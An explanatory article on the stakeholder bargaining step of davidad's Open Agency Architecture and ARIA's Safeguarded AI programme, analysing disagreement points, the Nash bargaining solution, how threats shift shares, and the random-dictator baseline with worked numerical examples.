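# Disagreement points and threats in the Open Agency Architecture's stakeholder bargaining

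## The proposal and its bargaining step

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building a very capable AI system that several parties govern together. These stakeholders could be states, companies or citizens' assemblies, and some could be rivals. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes under the name davidad, proposed the plan in December 2022. Each stakeholder states its goals and its view of how the world works. AI services then search for policies, which are rules for what the system does in each situation. A component called the "bargaining solver" selects the policy to deploy.

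Economists call the payoffs that each party would get if a negotiation failed the disagreement point. A party that would do well without a deal can hold out for more, and a party that can make a rival's no-deal outcome worse may gain from doing so or threatening to. A solver that computes its answer from a disagreement point creates the same incentives, and davidad wrote little about how to deal with them.

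### What the architecture is for

People in AI safety use "acute risk period" for the years in which somebody could build an AI system that causes a global catastrophe. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad aims for a system that helps to end this period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks of its own that are worse than the status quo. He meant it as a stopgap, to be followed by more ambitious work on human values, and did not claim that humanity could safely defer to it forever.

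The design separates three jobs: learning a model of the world and recording what people want, planning against that model and those wants, and acting in real time. Davidad's precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that also plans with a model it has learned. The approach can work at a larger scale only if several hypotheses hold. Scientists must be able to build a world-model that is accurate enough for the task and that people understand as well as they understand existing science. There must be a list of conditions that humans can understand and that, if met, make human survival very likely. A proof-checking algorithm must also be able to put firm bounds on how a trained policy will perform. Davidad expected that if one of these hypotheses were false, the builders would find out before deployment and the project would flop.

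The modest aim makes the bargaining easier because stakeholders only have to agree on the system's main task and some coarse limits on harm, not on a full account of the good.

### One policy, from model to deployment

Suppose two rival states, A and B, decide to build such a system together. An agenda-setting system first helps their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services that davidad called modellers then draft a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, and people review the drafts much as programmers review code. The model is a set of probability distributions, so planners can use the worst case among them where nobody knows the right odds. A version-control system records every edit, which reviewers approved it, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. A and B can therefore continue to disagree about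 some facts.

Another group of AI services, the elicitors, helps each state write its goals in the language of the model. A state might require, for example, that the system not raise anybody's risk of dying. Some elicitors act as critics, looking for futures that satisfy everything a state has written down but that its people would hate, so that the state can amend its list.

Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, then produces candidate policies for many different weightings of the stated goals. One candidate may lean towards A's wishes and another towards B's, while others fall in between. A verified simulator runs a candidate through unfavourable futures, with formal guarantees about the results, and the training process uses the failures to improve it. Finally, a proof shows that the policy meets the safety conditions relative to the model, but this does not help if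 the model is wrong about the world.

davidad described the next step, the bargaining solver, in a single sentence. The solver calculates each stakeholder's utility from deploying each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, meaning one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Any random numbers it needs come from a verifiable source such as drand, a public service that publishes random values at regular intervals. Because the source is public, neither A nor B can rig the draw or secretly repeat it until the result suits them.

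In May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, with davidad as a co-author, published a roadmap for a small prototype that made it clearer why a solver would need randomness. They favoured automated Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. When the available decisions are discrete, the solver can list the Pareto-optimal ones and then choose a probability for each. Davidad had already written code for two parties, in which the disagreement point is the expected result of letting one party, chosen by lot, decide alone; the 2022 post does not specify one.

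The selected policy must still pass a review. Stakeholders receive reports on the policy and on the status-quo trajectory, the course the world would probably take without it. They then decide whether the policy is ready, by weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers. Stakeholders can use such a vote as leverage. Davidad did not specify what happens if they reject the policy. He also did not connect the status-quo report with the solver, although the status-quo trajectory is an obvious candidate for the disagreement point.

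Once the stakeholders approve, the top-level policy starts running. It works at a high level of abstraction and hands concrete tasks to narrower policies with short time limits. The early texts leave open how long the top-level policy should run. Davidad suggested that the founding coalition might limit it to some number of decades, while an explanation of the plan that he proofread a few months later gives a week as an example. If A or B dislikes a one-week bargain, it can try again soon, but a bargain that lasts decades gives it a strong reason to fight over the terms.

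### Bargaining as the plan's answer to governance

Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) explains the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) and includes an annex that davidad largely wrote. There, he says the OAA offers a concrete proposal for governing the deployment of a transformative AI system. The process would elicit separate goals, and even separate world-models, from several stakeholders. It would then apply a bargaining solution over the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off.

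Davidad argued that leaders who are racing each other to build powerful AI will find a joint project easier to accept if they can see how its result will be governed, and if that result is better for everyone than the status quo. He noted that the leaders must also believe that even the winner of a race faces a considerable chance of existential catastrophe. He thought this belief was already fairly common among the relevant people and that others could come to share it. The belief also affects the bargaining, though he did not draw this conclusion. A leader who thinks the race is survivable and winnable will expect a high payoff without a deal, and will ask for more in return for joining.

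Kolly and Segerie were less sure of the politics. They listed among their main criticisms that the plan puts a political bargain in the place of outer alignment, the task of giving an AI system an objective that really matches what people want. A formal solver makes the final decision, but somebody has to settle its inputs first:

- Who are the stakeholders? Countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies and future generations are all candidates.
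- Who speaks for each of them?
- How much weight does each one get?
- How does anyone measure what each stakeholder gains or loses in each scenario?

Davidad conceded part of this in the annex, where he wrote that imposing the architecture is not enough and that someone must also say something substantive about who gets to be a stakeholder with high bargaining power. He gave citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples. He treats bargaining power here as something the founders hand out, but some of it comes from what a party can do outside the process, since that affects what everyone gets if the process fails. A's army, for example, would give A bargaining power whatever voting weights the founding charter set.

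The roadmap by Turan and colleagues suggests a practical measurement method for small applications such as participatory budgeting. Participants name the features of a decision that they care about, and the software proposes a numerical measure for each, such as the Gini coefficient for fairness. All features start with equal weight. Participants then move sliders and see the options rearrange on a line from the worst outcome to the best. The method gives every participant a scale with the same two ends, but it leaves open whether one person's whole scale should count for as much as another's, which would be contested between states.

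In the annex's timetable, Davidad hoped that AI laboratories would commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest. By then he wanted, among other things, a detailed bargaining mechanism, which he compared to the S-process, a procedure for allocating grants among competing proposals.

### Safeguarded AI and the work on aggregation

Davidad then took the plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, where he became a programme director and launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million. In March 2024 he added a note to his original post, saying that the programme's thesis had made most of the post outdated and that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper noun, although he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. The programme kept the plan's formal world-models, safety specifications and proofs.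 It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other AI systems' behaviour against them.

Bargaining remained a research question in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October that offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on the programme's social side. Its list of open problems included "Quantitative bargaining solutions". ARIA wanted to know which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. One example it gave was a method that explores the Pareto frontier by reinforcement learning and finds the policy that implements a bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps. The problem statement contains nothing about disagreement points or threats.

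ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams. The team whose work is closest to the bargaining solver is "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. It studies how to combine differing views about acceptable risk. Its members come mostly from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

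Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a paper from this project, asked which options a society should consent to, given each voter's views. Each voter reports a utility for every option and the set of options they would accept. The researchers recommend a rule that lets a minority block the options it likes least, as long as none of its members accepts them. Among 100 voters, a united group of 20 can rule out up to a quarter of the options even if the other 80 favour them, and no option passes without the approval of at least half the voters. The researchers also tested simpler rules on existing data. In one set of 319 cases, people had ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. In 50 of those cases, plain majority approval let through an answer that a minority could have blocked under proportional veto rights.

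*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a setting closer to the OAA's. Stakeholders answer only "accept" or "reject" to proposed AI deployments or random mixtures of deployments. The algorithm either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists. It determines a stakeholder's exact limits only when that stakeholder rejects the current proposal, which avoids many questions.

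Both papers assume honest answers, and Dong and colleagues left incentives to future work. Neither paper covers the solver's main job, which is to choose among many acceptable options when the parties disagree about which is best. A veto rule only removes options, and an acceptability test only finds some option that everyone can accept.

Meanwhile, the programme around this work changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, davidad explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected. ARIA had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because he now expected many of the required capabilities to arrive by default. The £18 million set aside for that part of the programme went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Davidad later became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director.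 In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, cybersecurity is now the main application, and eight new projects in that field share £22 million.

The aggregation work has a small place in the new programme. Ammann still listed quantitative bargaining solutions among the open challenges, now with the added difficulty that information about people's preferences may be partial or uncertain. The tooling budget that covers this work is fully allocated, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. In 2024 ARIA expected to open a further £1 million call around late 2026 for evaluating the technology's social effects. The only open funding on ARIA's *Funded projects* page is for cybersecurity.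 Threats matter most when rival states bargain over a shared AI system. That case is now further from the programme's plans than it was in 2022, but anyone who takes up the idea again will face the same theoretical problem.

### The vocabulary, and two states with 100 units to share

A party's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that party's own standards. When the outcome is uncertain, the usual method is to multiply each possible utility by its probability and add the results. The numbers are meaningful only within one party's scale, so a utility of 60 for A and 40 for B does not mean that A is happier unless the two scales are made comparable.

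The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that some policy, or some lottery over policies, can deliver. Lotteries can make a large difference, as Choo and colleagues show with a small example in which three stakeholders judge three options and each refuses anything below its minimum.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery (25%, 60%, 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
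| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each option on its own falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum, but the lottery meets all three. An operator could implement a lottery by sending 90% of requests to a strong but riskier model and 10% to a very robust one, instead of making one draw for everything.

The frontier is the edge of the feasible set, where no party can gain without another losing. A Pareto-optimal solver always picks a point on it. The disagreement point is the list of utilities that the solver treats as the result of no agreement, and each party's entry in that list is its no-deal payoff. Individual rationality requires that no party gets less from the agreement than its no-deal payoff. The minimums in the table impose the same requirement if each stakeholder's minimum is the value it puts on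 what would otherwise happen. Choo and colleagues mention several possible no-deal outcomes, including the system now in use, a policy approved earlier and a cautious baseline. These can differ widely, so whether an agreement is better than no deal can depend on which one is chosen.

Suppose states A and B can share 100 units of benefit from a jointly governed AI system. They can divide the units in any proportion, and for simplicity each unit is worth one point of utility to either state. The feasible set is all pairs (a, b) in which neither number is negative and a + b is at most 100, and its frontier is the line a + b = 100. Without a deal, each state gets 20, so the disagreement point is (20, 20). An agreement on the frontier adds 60 units to their combined 40.

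Individual rationality rules out any split that gives either state less than 20, which leaves the stretch of the frontier from (20, 80) to (80, 20). Both states prefer any point strictly between those ends to having no deal, but any move along the line that helps one state hurts the other by the same amount. An acceptability test would pass both (25, 75) and (75, 25), so it cannot choose between them.

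The straight frontier assumes that the benefits divide freely. Suppose instead that only two policies exist, one worth 100 to A and nothing to B, and the other the reverse. Neither policy is individually rational, because one state would get less than its no-deal payoff of 20. A fair coin toss between them is individually rational, because it gives each state an expected 50, and it lies on the same line. But this is true only before the toss. The loser ends up with nothing, so if the review comes afterward, the loser has a strong reason to vote against the result.

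Finally, suppose A finds a way to cut B's no-deal payoff from 20 to 0 while keeping its own at 20. The system still produces 100 units and the frontier does not move. But individual rationality now allows every split from (20, 80) to (100, 0), and the newly permitted splits all favour A. How many units A gains depends on the rule that picks a point from this range.

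## How the Nash solution turns no-deal payoffs into shares

The rule that Turan and colleagues favoured for the solver comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash asked how much two people should each expect to get when they can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

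He also limited the paper to cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This excludes threats, so his argument does not cover a state that worsens its rival's no-deal outcome. A solver that uses his formula will still respond to such a change, because the formula takes only a feasible set and a disagreement point as inputs. Nash analyzed the case in which both sides choose threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950).

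### Four assumptions and a product

Nash did not model the haggling. He listed properties that a reasonable agreement should have and showed that only one rule has all of them. Later writers usually count four:

- **Efficiency.** The parties do not settle on an outcome if another would be better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they get equal utilities.
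- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose some outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- **Scale invariance.** The agreement stays the same if a party measures its utility in different units or from a different zero.

Nash built the last property into his definition of utility and stated the other three as assumptions. The rule that satisfies all four considers the feasible outcomes (a, b) that give each party at least its no-deal payoff, dA or dB, and picks the one with the largest value of (a − dA)(b − dB).

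The proof starts by setting both no-deal payoffs to zero and choosing units so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities becomes (1, 1). Every feasible point then lies on or below the line a + b = 2. If one lay above it, a lottery giving that point a small chance and (1, 1) the rest would also be feasible, and its product would exceed the maximum of 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that has one side on the line and treats the parties alike. If the whole square were feasible, symmetry and efficiency would leave (1, 1) as the only possible agreement. The original set is smaller and still contains (1, 1), so by independence it has the same solution.

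Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that strict individual rationality can replace efficiency as an assumption. It requires each party to gain something from the deal, and it leads to the same formula.

The independence assumption is easier to doubt. If A gives up every outcome that is better for it than the Nash solution, the solution still does not change. Some other bargaining solutions drop the assumption for that reason.

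### Utilities without a common unit

Scale invariance makes the solution attractive for rival states. If B multiplies all its utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, and the same outcome still has the largest product. The solver therefore doesn't need a rule for whether a point on A's scale matters more than a point on B's. B also gains nothing by exaggerating all its utilities by the same factor, although it might gain by misstating its preferences or its no-deal payoff.

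In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter goods but have no money. The last column shows the trade his solution selects.

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | Bill |
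| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | Jack |

Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. Jack gets the ball although Bill assigns it a higher number. A rule that maximised the total would leave the ball with Bill, but its result depends on the units. If Jack multiplied all his numbers by ten, he would get everything under that rule except the pen, where the two would tie. The Nash solution would still be the same trade.

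The Nash solution never compares the two states' utility scales, so it cannot reflect whether one state's need is more urgent than the other's in some absolute sense.

People seem to find the product rule a reasonable compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, showed participants three health-policy proposals that would affect three equal groups differently, for example by cutting the wait for an appointment. When one proposal had the largest product and another had the largest sum, participants strongly preferred the one with the largest product. But the researchers fixed every group's no-deal payoff at one, so the result does not show whether people would accept a rule that rewards a strong fallback.

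### What a threat earns on a straight frontier

Suppose two states divide a total of S units, with A getting a and B getting S − a. Their gains over no deal are a − dA and S − a − dB. These always add up to S − dA − dB, which economists call the surplus. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each state gets its no-deal payoff plus half the surplus. For A, this comes to

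dA + (S − dA − dB)/2 = (S + dA − dB)/2.

B gets the rest, (S + dB − dA)/2. A's share of the deal rises by half a unit when A's no-deal payoff rises by one unit or B's falls by one unit.

With 100 units to share and no-deal payoffs of (20, 20), the states get 50 each. The table gives the new deal for several threats A might make.

| A's threat | Disagreement point | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | (20, 20) | (50, 50) |
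| Would cost B 20 and A nothing | (20, 0) | (60, 40) |
| Would cost B 20 and A 5 | (15, 0) | (57.5, 42.5) |
| Would cost B 20 and A 20 | (0, 0) | (50, 50) |
| Would cost B 10 and A 20 | (0, 10) | (45, 55) |

A threat that would take h units from B and c units from A changes A's share by (h − c)/2, so A's share grows whenever the threat would hurt B more than A. If B gives in, A never carries out the threat and does not lose the c units. But A may also have to use up resources preparing the threat, and A loses those whether or not B gives in. Suppose A had to spend 10 units on weapons to make B believe a threat that would take 20 units from B and 5 from A. A's share would grow by only 7.5 units, less than A spent on the weapons.

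A party's gain over no deal is a poor measure of how well it has done. B's gain was 30 before the threat and 42.5 after it, although the threat left B 7.5 units worse off. A report to stakeholders that listed only each party's gain would make the coerced bargain look better than the original one.

A could also have reached (60, 40) by raising its own no-deal payoff from 20 to 40, perhaps by building up its economy. Under the formula, A gains as much from doing that as from a threat that takes 20 from B and nothing from A.

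Switching to another standard rule does not help here. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) note in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that all the well-known bargaining solutions of this type give the same split when risk-neutral parties divide a fixed sum.

The founders of a joint project might give A more bargaining power by using a weighted Nash solution, in which A receives a share w of the surplus and B receives 1 − w. A then gains from a threat if w × h is greater than (1 − w) × c. With w at 0.75, A gains from any threat that would hurt B more than a third as much as it would hurt A. The threat that would lower B's no-deal payoff by 20 and A's by 5 now brings A 13.75 units instead of 7.5. B gains only from threats that would hurt A more than three times as much as they would hurt B. Formal bargaining power and the power to threaten therefore reinforce each other.

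### Curved frontiers and corners

Most real frontiers are curved. A may care a great deal about a few provisions that B can grant with little loss, and much less about everything else. Moving along the frontier towards A then lowers B's payoff slowly at first and faster later.

Let λ be the steepness of the frontier at the Nash solution, meaning the utility B would lose per extra unit for A. Raising A's utility by a tiny amount ε adds ε times B's gain to the product of their gains and subtracts λε times A's gain. At the maximum these effects cancel out, so B's gain equals λ times A's gain. On the straight frontier λ is 1, so the gains are equal. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* describe the Nash solution this way, as an extension of equal gains to curved frontiers.

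The threat rule needs the same conversion. A gains from a threat if B's loss h, measured on B's scale, is greater than λ × c, where c is A's own loss on A's scale. If λ is 2, a threat that would reduce A's payoff by 5 has to reduce B's by more than 10. On a smooth frontier, this test works for threats of any size with λ taken at the original solution, but the more sharply the frontier bends, the less A gains from a successful threat. The conversion rate depends only on the trade-offs that the available policies allow at the margin, not on a judgement about whose losses matter more.

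At a corner, a small threat may gain nothing. Bill and Jack's trade is at a corner because each item goes whole to one person unless they agree to a lottery. Suppose Bill could threaten, without losing anything himself, to destroy Jack's pen if they failed to trade. Jack's no-deal payoff would fall by 1, but the agreement would not change. If Bill threatened to destroy the hat as well, Jack's no-deal payoff would fall by 3, and Bill would get to keep the ball.

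This matters for the prototype that Turan and colleagues planned, because lotteries over discrete decisions give two parties a frontier of straight edges that meet at corners. Along an edge, even a small threat would move the outcome.

### Three or more stakeholders

In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), the economist William Thomson found that under the best-known solutions, including Nash's, a party never does worse when its no-deal payoff rises while the feasible set and everyone else's no-deal payoffs stay the same. If there are only two parties and the outcome stays on the frontier, the other party cannot gain. In larger groups, another party may also gain.

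Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, showed that with three or more parties, this problem affects both the Nash solution and its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The egalitarian solution, which gives every party the same gain over no deal, avoids it but needs utilities that are comparable across parties. Under a rule with this problem, raising A's no-deal payoff while lowering B's can leave A worse off or B better off. If A threatens to lower only B's no-deal payoff, B cannot gain, but another party may also lose, and that party could be A.

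Designers could check for such cases before using a solver. *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) gives an exact condition under which small rises in a party's no-deal payoff benefit only that party. It uses a table of how strongly each party's share responds to each no-deal payoff. For a particular frontier, this table would show which stakeholders could gain from hurting which others.

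These surprises don't occur on a straight frontier, but a threat can also benefit parties who didn't make it. Suppose A, B and C share 100 units and each would get 20 without a deal. The surplus is 40, so each gets 33.3. If A can cut B's no-deal payoff to 0 without lowering its own, the deal becomes 40 for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. C gains as much as A without threatening anyone. If the threat also lowers A's no-deal payoff, then with three parties it must lower B's by more than twice as much to benefit A, because A gains only a third of what B loses in the no-deal outcome.

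A does better if it can hurt both rivals at once. If it cuts the no-deal payoffs of B and C to 0, A gets 46.7 units and B and C get 26.7 each. In a large coalition, the most profitable threats are therefore often against something that all the other members depend on.

### How strongly people respond

In theory, a one-unit rise in a party's own no-deal payoff raises its share by half a unit, and the same rise in its rival's no-deal payoff lowers it by half a unit. The sizes of the two effects should therefore add up to one. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), Anbarci and Feltovich had people divide a sum of money with changing partners. The researchers drew each no-deal payoff at random from between 5% and 45% of the total, and both partners knew the total and both payoffs.

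Participants responded about half as much as the theory predicts. The combined effect was roughly 0.4 when partners each made a single demand at the same time, and about 0.6 when they could exchange proposals freely. The pattern held in early and late rounds and under moderate changes in the stakes. Standard models of risk aversion could not explain it, but a simple model in which people also care about their partner's payoff could.

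One possible explanation was the pull of the 50–50 split. To test this, Anbarci and Feltovich ran a second experiment at the University of Aberdeen with 176 participants, mostly students, in which some pairs had no acceptable equal split. Participants spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added £0.15 to their no-deal payoff for that round. They then bargained in pairs over £10, either by making a single simultaneous demand each or by exchanging proposals for up to two minutes. Some participants had shorter strings than others, so in about a quarter of the 440 pairs, one partner earned a no-deal payoff above £5 and would have lost money by accepting half.

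| Combined effect in agreed deals (theory predicts 1) | Both no-deal payoffs below half | One no-deal payoff above half |
|---|---|---|
| Single simultaneous demands | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Free exchange of proposals | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The estimate of 0.87 was the only one close enough to 1 to be statistically consistent with the theory. Equal splits made up 42% of agreements in free bargaining when neither partner would get more than half without a deal, but only 8% when one would. The equal split clearly keeps people from using their full leverage, though in the simultaneous-demand game they still under-responded somewhat even without it.

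Earlier work found an even stronger norm. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which Anbarci and Feltovich review, many pairs who met face to face split the money equally, even though one partner could have got far more by refusing. A 1985 follow-up suggested that people use a strong position more readily if they feel they have earned it and the instructions make clear that using it is acceptable. State negotiators usually have a mandate to press their country's advantage, so they may hold back less than students do.

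People bargaining freely in the 2013 experiment shifted their agreed shares by about 0.3 units for each unit of change in a no-deal payoff, while an automated solver would apply the full 0.5 that the theory predicts. If A threatened to take 20 from B while losing 5 itself, A would gain about 4.5 units at the experimental rate and 7.5 from the solver. The break-even point would be the same in both cases, since people responded about equally to their own and their partner's no-deal payoffs. Using a Nash solver could therefore increase the gain from threats that are already profitable for the party making them.

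The solver has an advantage over human bargainers because it always finds an agreement when one exists. In the Aberdeen experiment, 20% of pairs who bargained freely and 38% of those who made simultaneous demands ended without a deal, even though every pair had something to gain. Participants drew or earned their no-deal payoffs, and no partner deliberately lowered them, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to threats, which they may resist more than bad luck.

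### Language models as bargainers

Language models that negotiate in conversation can depart from the theory differently. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) placed models in six buyer–seller scenarios in which one or both sides had a strong or weak position. A strong position meant a good alternative to the deal and little time pressure. The models' opening offers mostly did not reflect their leverage, and even weak sellers began at extremely high prices. The models also tended to concede more when strong than when weak. Final prices clustered at the edges of the range both sides could accept, and GPT-4.1-nano reached the seller's maximum of $235,000 in four of the six scenarios.

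That experiment used models that are now old, and it changed the alternatives and the time pressure together, so it cannot give a figure comparable to Anbarci and Feltovich's. Two newer experiments set the no-deal payoff to zero for both sides. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller bargain over everyday goods without full information about each other. The Nash solution is the price halfway between what the item is worth to each, and the researchers use it as a benchmark for how evenly the models share the surplus.

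*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) focuses on patience, the other main source of bargaining power in economic theory. In its main experiments, agents lose value the longer they negotiate. An extension with nine models and 540 negotiations removed every mention of time pressure from the prompts, but both sides still got nothing if they failed to agree within ten rounds. Neither 2026 design measures how a better or worse fallback changes the split.

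## Which disagreement point the proposal uses

Davidad first named a disagreement point for the whole plan in August 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which pairs thirteen problems with the plan's answer to each. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses this list to sort current research agendas.

The thirteenth problem is ethical. Davidad wrote that anyone planning to end the acute risk period has a duty to propose something as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. He added that, as a practical matter, engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals. His one-sentence solution is for the project to accept different models and specifications from all stakeholders and look for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy",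 the baseline from his earlier code for two parties.

### An imaginary lottery

The random dictator baseline uses a hypothetical lottery in which a fair draw picks one stakeholder, who then chooses its favorite policy. Each stakeholder's no-deal payoff is its expected utility from this lottery, and the solver searches for an outcome that all of them prefer to the lottery.

When states A and B share 100 units, A would choose (100, 0) and B would choose (0, 100), so the baseline is (50, 50). If the frontier is straight, this baseline is already efficient and the solver cannot improve on it. Now suppose the states care about different provisions, so a compromise policy worth 70 to each is also available. The baseline is still (50, 50), but the Nash solution is (70, 70).

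This baseline appeals to rival states because their armies and economies don't affect it. It depends only on what the shared system could do and how the parties rank those options, so it stays the same if A threatens to cut what B would have without a deal from 20 to 0. It is also always feasible because it is a lottery over available policies, whereas a baseline taken from the outside world may not be. For example, if each state expected 60 units without a deal, no division of 100 units could satisfy both.

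Before a solver can use it, someone has to decide how to break ties and who gets a ticket. If two policies both give A its maximum of 100, but one leaves B with nothing and the other leaves B with 30, then B's no-deal payoff is either 50 or 65, depending on which policy A would pick. As for tickets, Davidad described the aim in terms of citizens and the solution in terms of stakeholders. Populous countries would have more influence with one ticket per citizen than with one per state. If A can bring in an ally with identical goals as a third stakeholder, A's favourite policy has a two-in-three chance of being drawn.

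The same baseline appears in philosophical work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom had suggested an imaginary parliament in which moral theories send delegates to negotiate, each with some chance of becoming dictator. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) applied the Nash solution to such a negotiation, with the random dictator as the disagreement point. In the later journal version, they concluded that the model did much of what people had hoped for, but left open whether it was better than maximising expected moral value with a suitable way of comparing theories.

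The first serious objection to davidad's baseline was about people and states, who sometimes want each other to suffer. This is less of a problem among one person's moral theories, because a theory rarely counts an outcome as better just because it is worse by another theory's standards.

### When the dictator wants others hurt

Thomas Cederborg, a researcher who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, raised the objection in the comments under davidad's list. Some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture. If the lottery could pick one of them, and a very capable AI would then carry out that person's wishes, everyone else has a terrible expected outcome and would accept very bad terms to avoid the lottery.

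The two-state example shows how large the effect can be. Add one policy to the system's options, worth −300 to A and 101 to B. If the draw picks A, the result is still (100, 0). If it picks B, B now chooses the cruel policy, because 101 is more than 100. The baseline becomes:

- for A, (100 − 300)/2 = −100
- for B, (0 + 101)/2 = 50.5

The lottery is now so bad for A that equal gains over it would leave A below zero. Once A is at zero, B can gain more only by mixing in the cruel policy, which takes 300 units from A for each unit B gains. The product of gains is therefore largest at (0, 100). Without the cruel policy the solution was (50, 50), so A loses all 50 units because of an option that nobody will use.

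B changed the outcome without threatening anybody, just by ranking the cruel policy slightly above its best ordinary one. If that policy were worth 99 to B instead of 101, B would not choose it as dictator, and the solution would go back to (50, 50). A small change in one party's stated preferences can decide the bargain, so B has a reason to overstate how much it values the cruel policy. With B's value held at 101, A loses about a quarter of a unit for each unit of harm the policy would do to it, and ends up with nothing once that harm reaches 199.

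Cederborg had already described the problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. One version used Bostrom's parliament to settle disagreements. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note that a reader quotes under Cederborg's post. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Under a random dictator, the other 99% face a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, which averages −0.01. Getting nothing is slightly better than that, so the hostile 1% can demand the entire future. Yudkowsky thought this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point.

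Whether they would get what they demand depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose there are 100 people, one of them hostile. The other 99 all want the same heaven, and everyone's utility is proportional to the resources spent on what they want. As dictator, the hostile person would get as much utility from creating hell as from having all the resources. The Nash solution gives this person 2% of the resources, compared with 1% for someone with no wish to hurt anyone. The share stays small because the Nash solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains, and giving the hostile person more reduces the gains of the other 99. To take everything, the hostile person would need a hell 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good.

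Another commenter under Cederborg's post argued that true fanatics are too rare to have much influence. Under the Nash rule, this is plausible for a large population, though less so if the worst suffering is vastly more intense than the best happiness. The argument does not apply when two or three states bargain and one is hostile.

### Davidad's reply and what it lets back in

Davidad answered that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with "no superintelligence". Torturing heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so no dictator could order it.

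Suppose each state would have 20 in the world without superintelligence. If the draw picks A, A must leave B at least 20, so it chooses (80, 20). If the draw picks B, B chooses (20, 80). The average is (50, 50). The reply works on this point because adding the cruel policy does not change this average, since −300 is far below A's minimum.

But the dictator's choices now depend on conditions outside the system, and a party can change those. The threat from the earlier example would cost B 20 and A 5 if there were no deal, so the payoffs without superintelligence become (15, 0). As dictator, A can now choose (100, 0), while B has to leave A its 15 and chooses (15, 85). The average is (57.5, 42.5), the same as the Nash solution with (15, 0) as the disagreement point.

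The match holds for any such threat. A gets 100 − dB when it dictates and dA when B dictates, and the average of the two is (100 + dA − dB)/2, which is also A's Nash share. With equal chances and a straight frontier, the lottery already gives the Nash outcome, so the solver changes nothing. The reply therefore stops threats that the AI system itself would carry out, but it allows threats to make the world without that system worse. Davidad's original wording had the opposite weakness. Founders could reduce the new weakness by fixing the comparison world at a past date.

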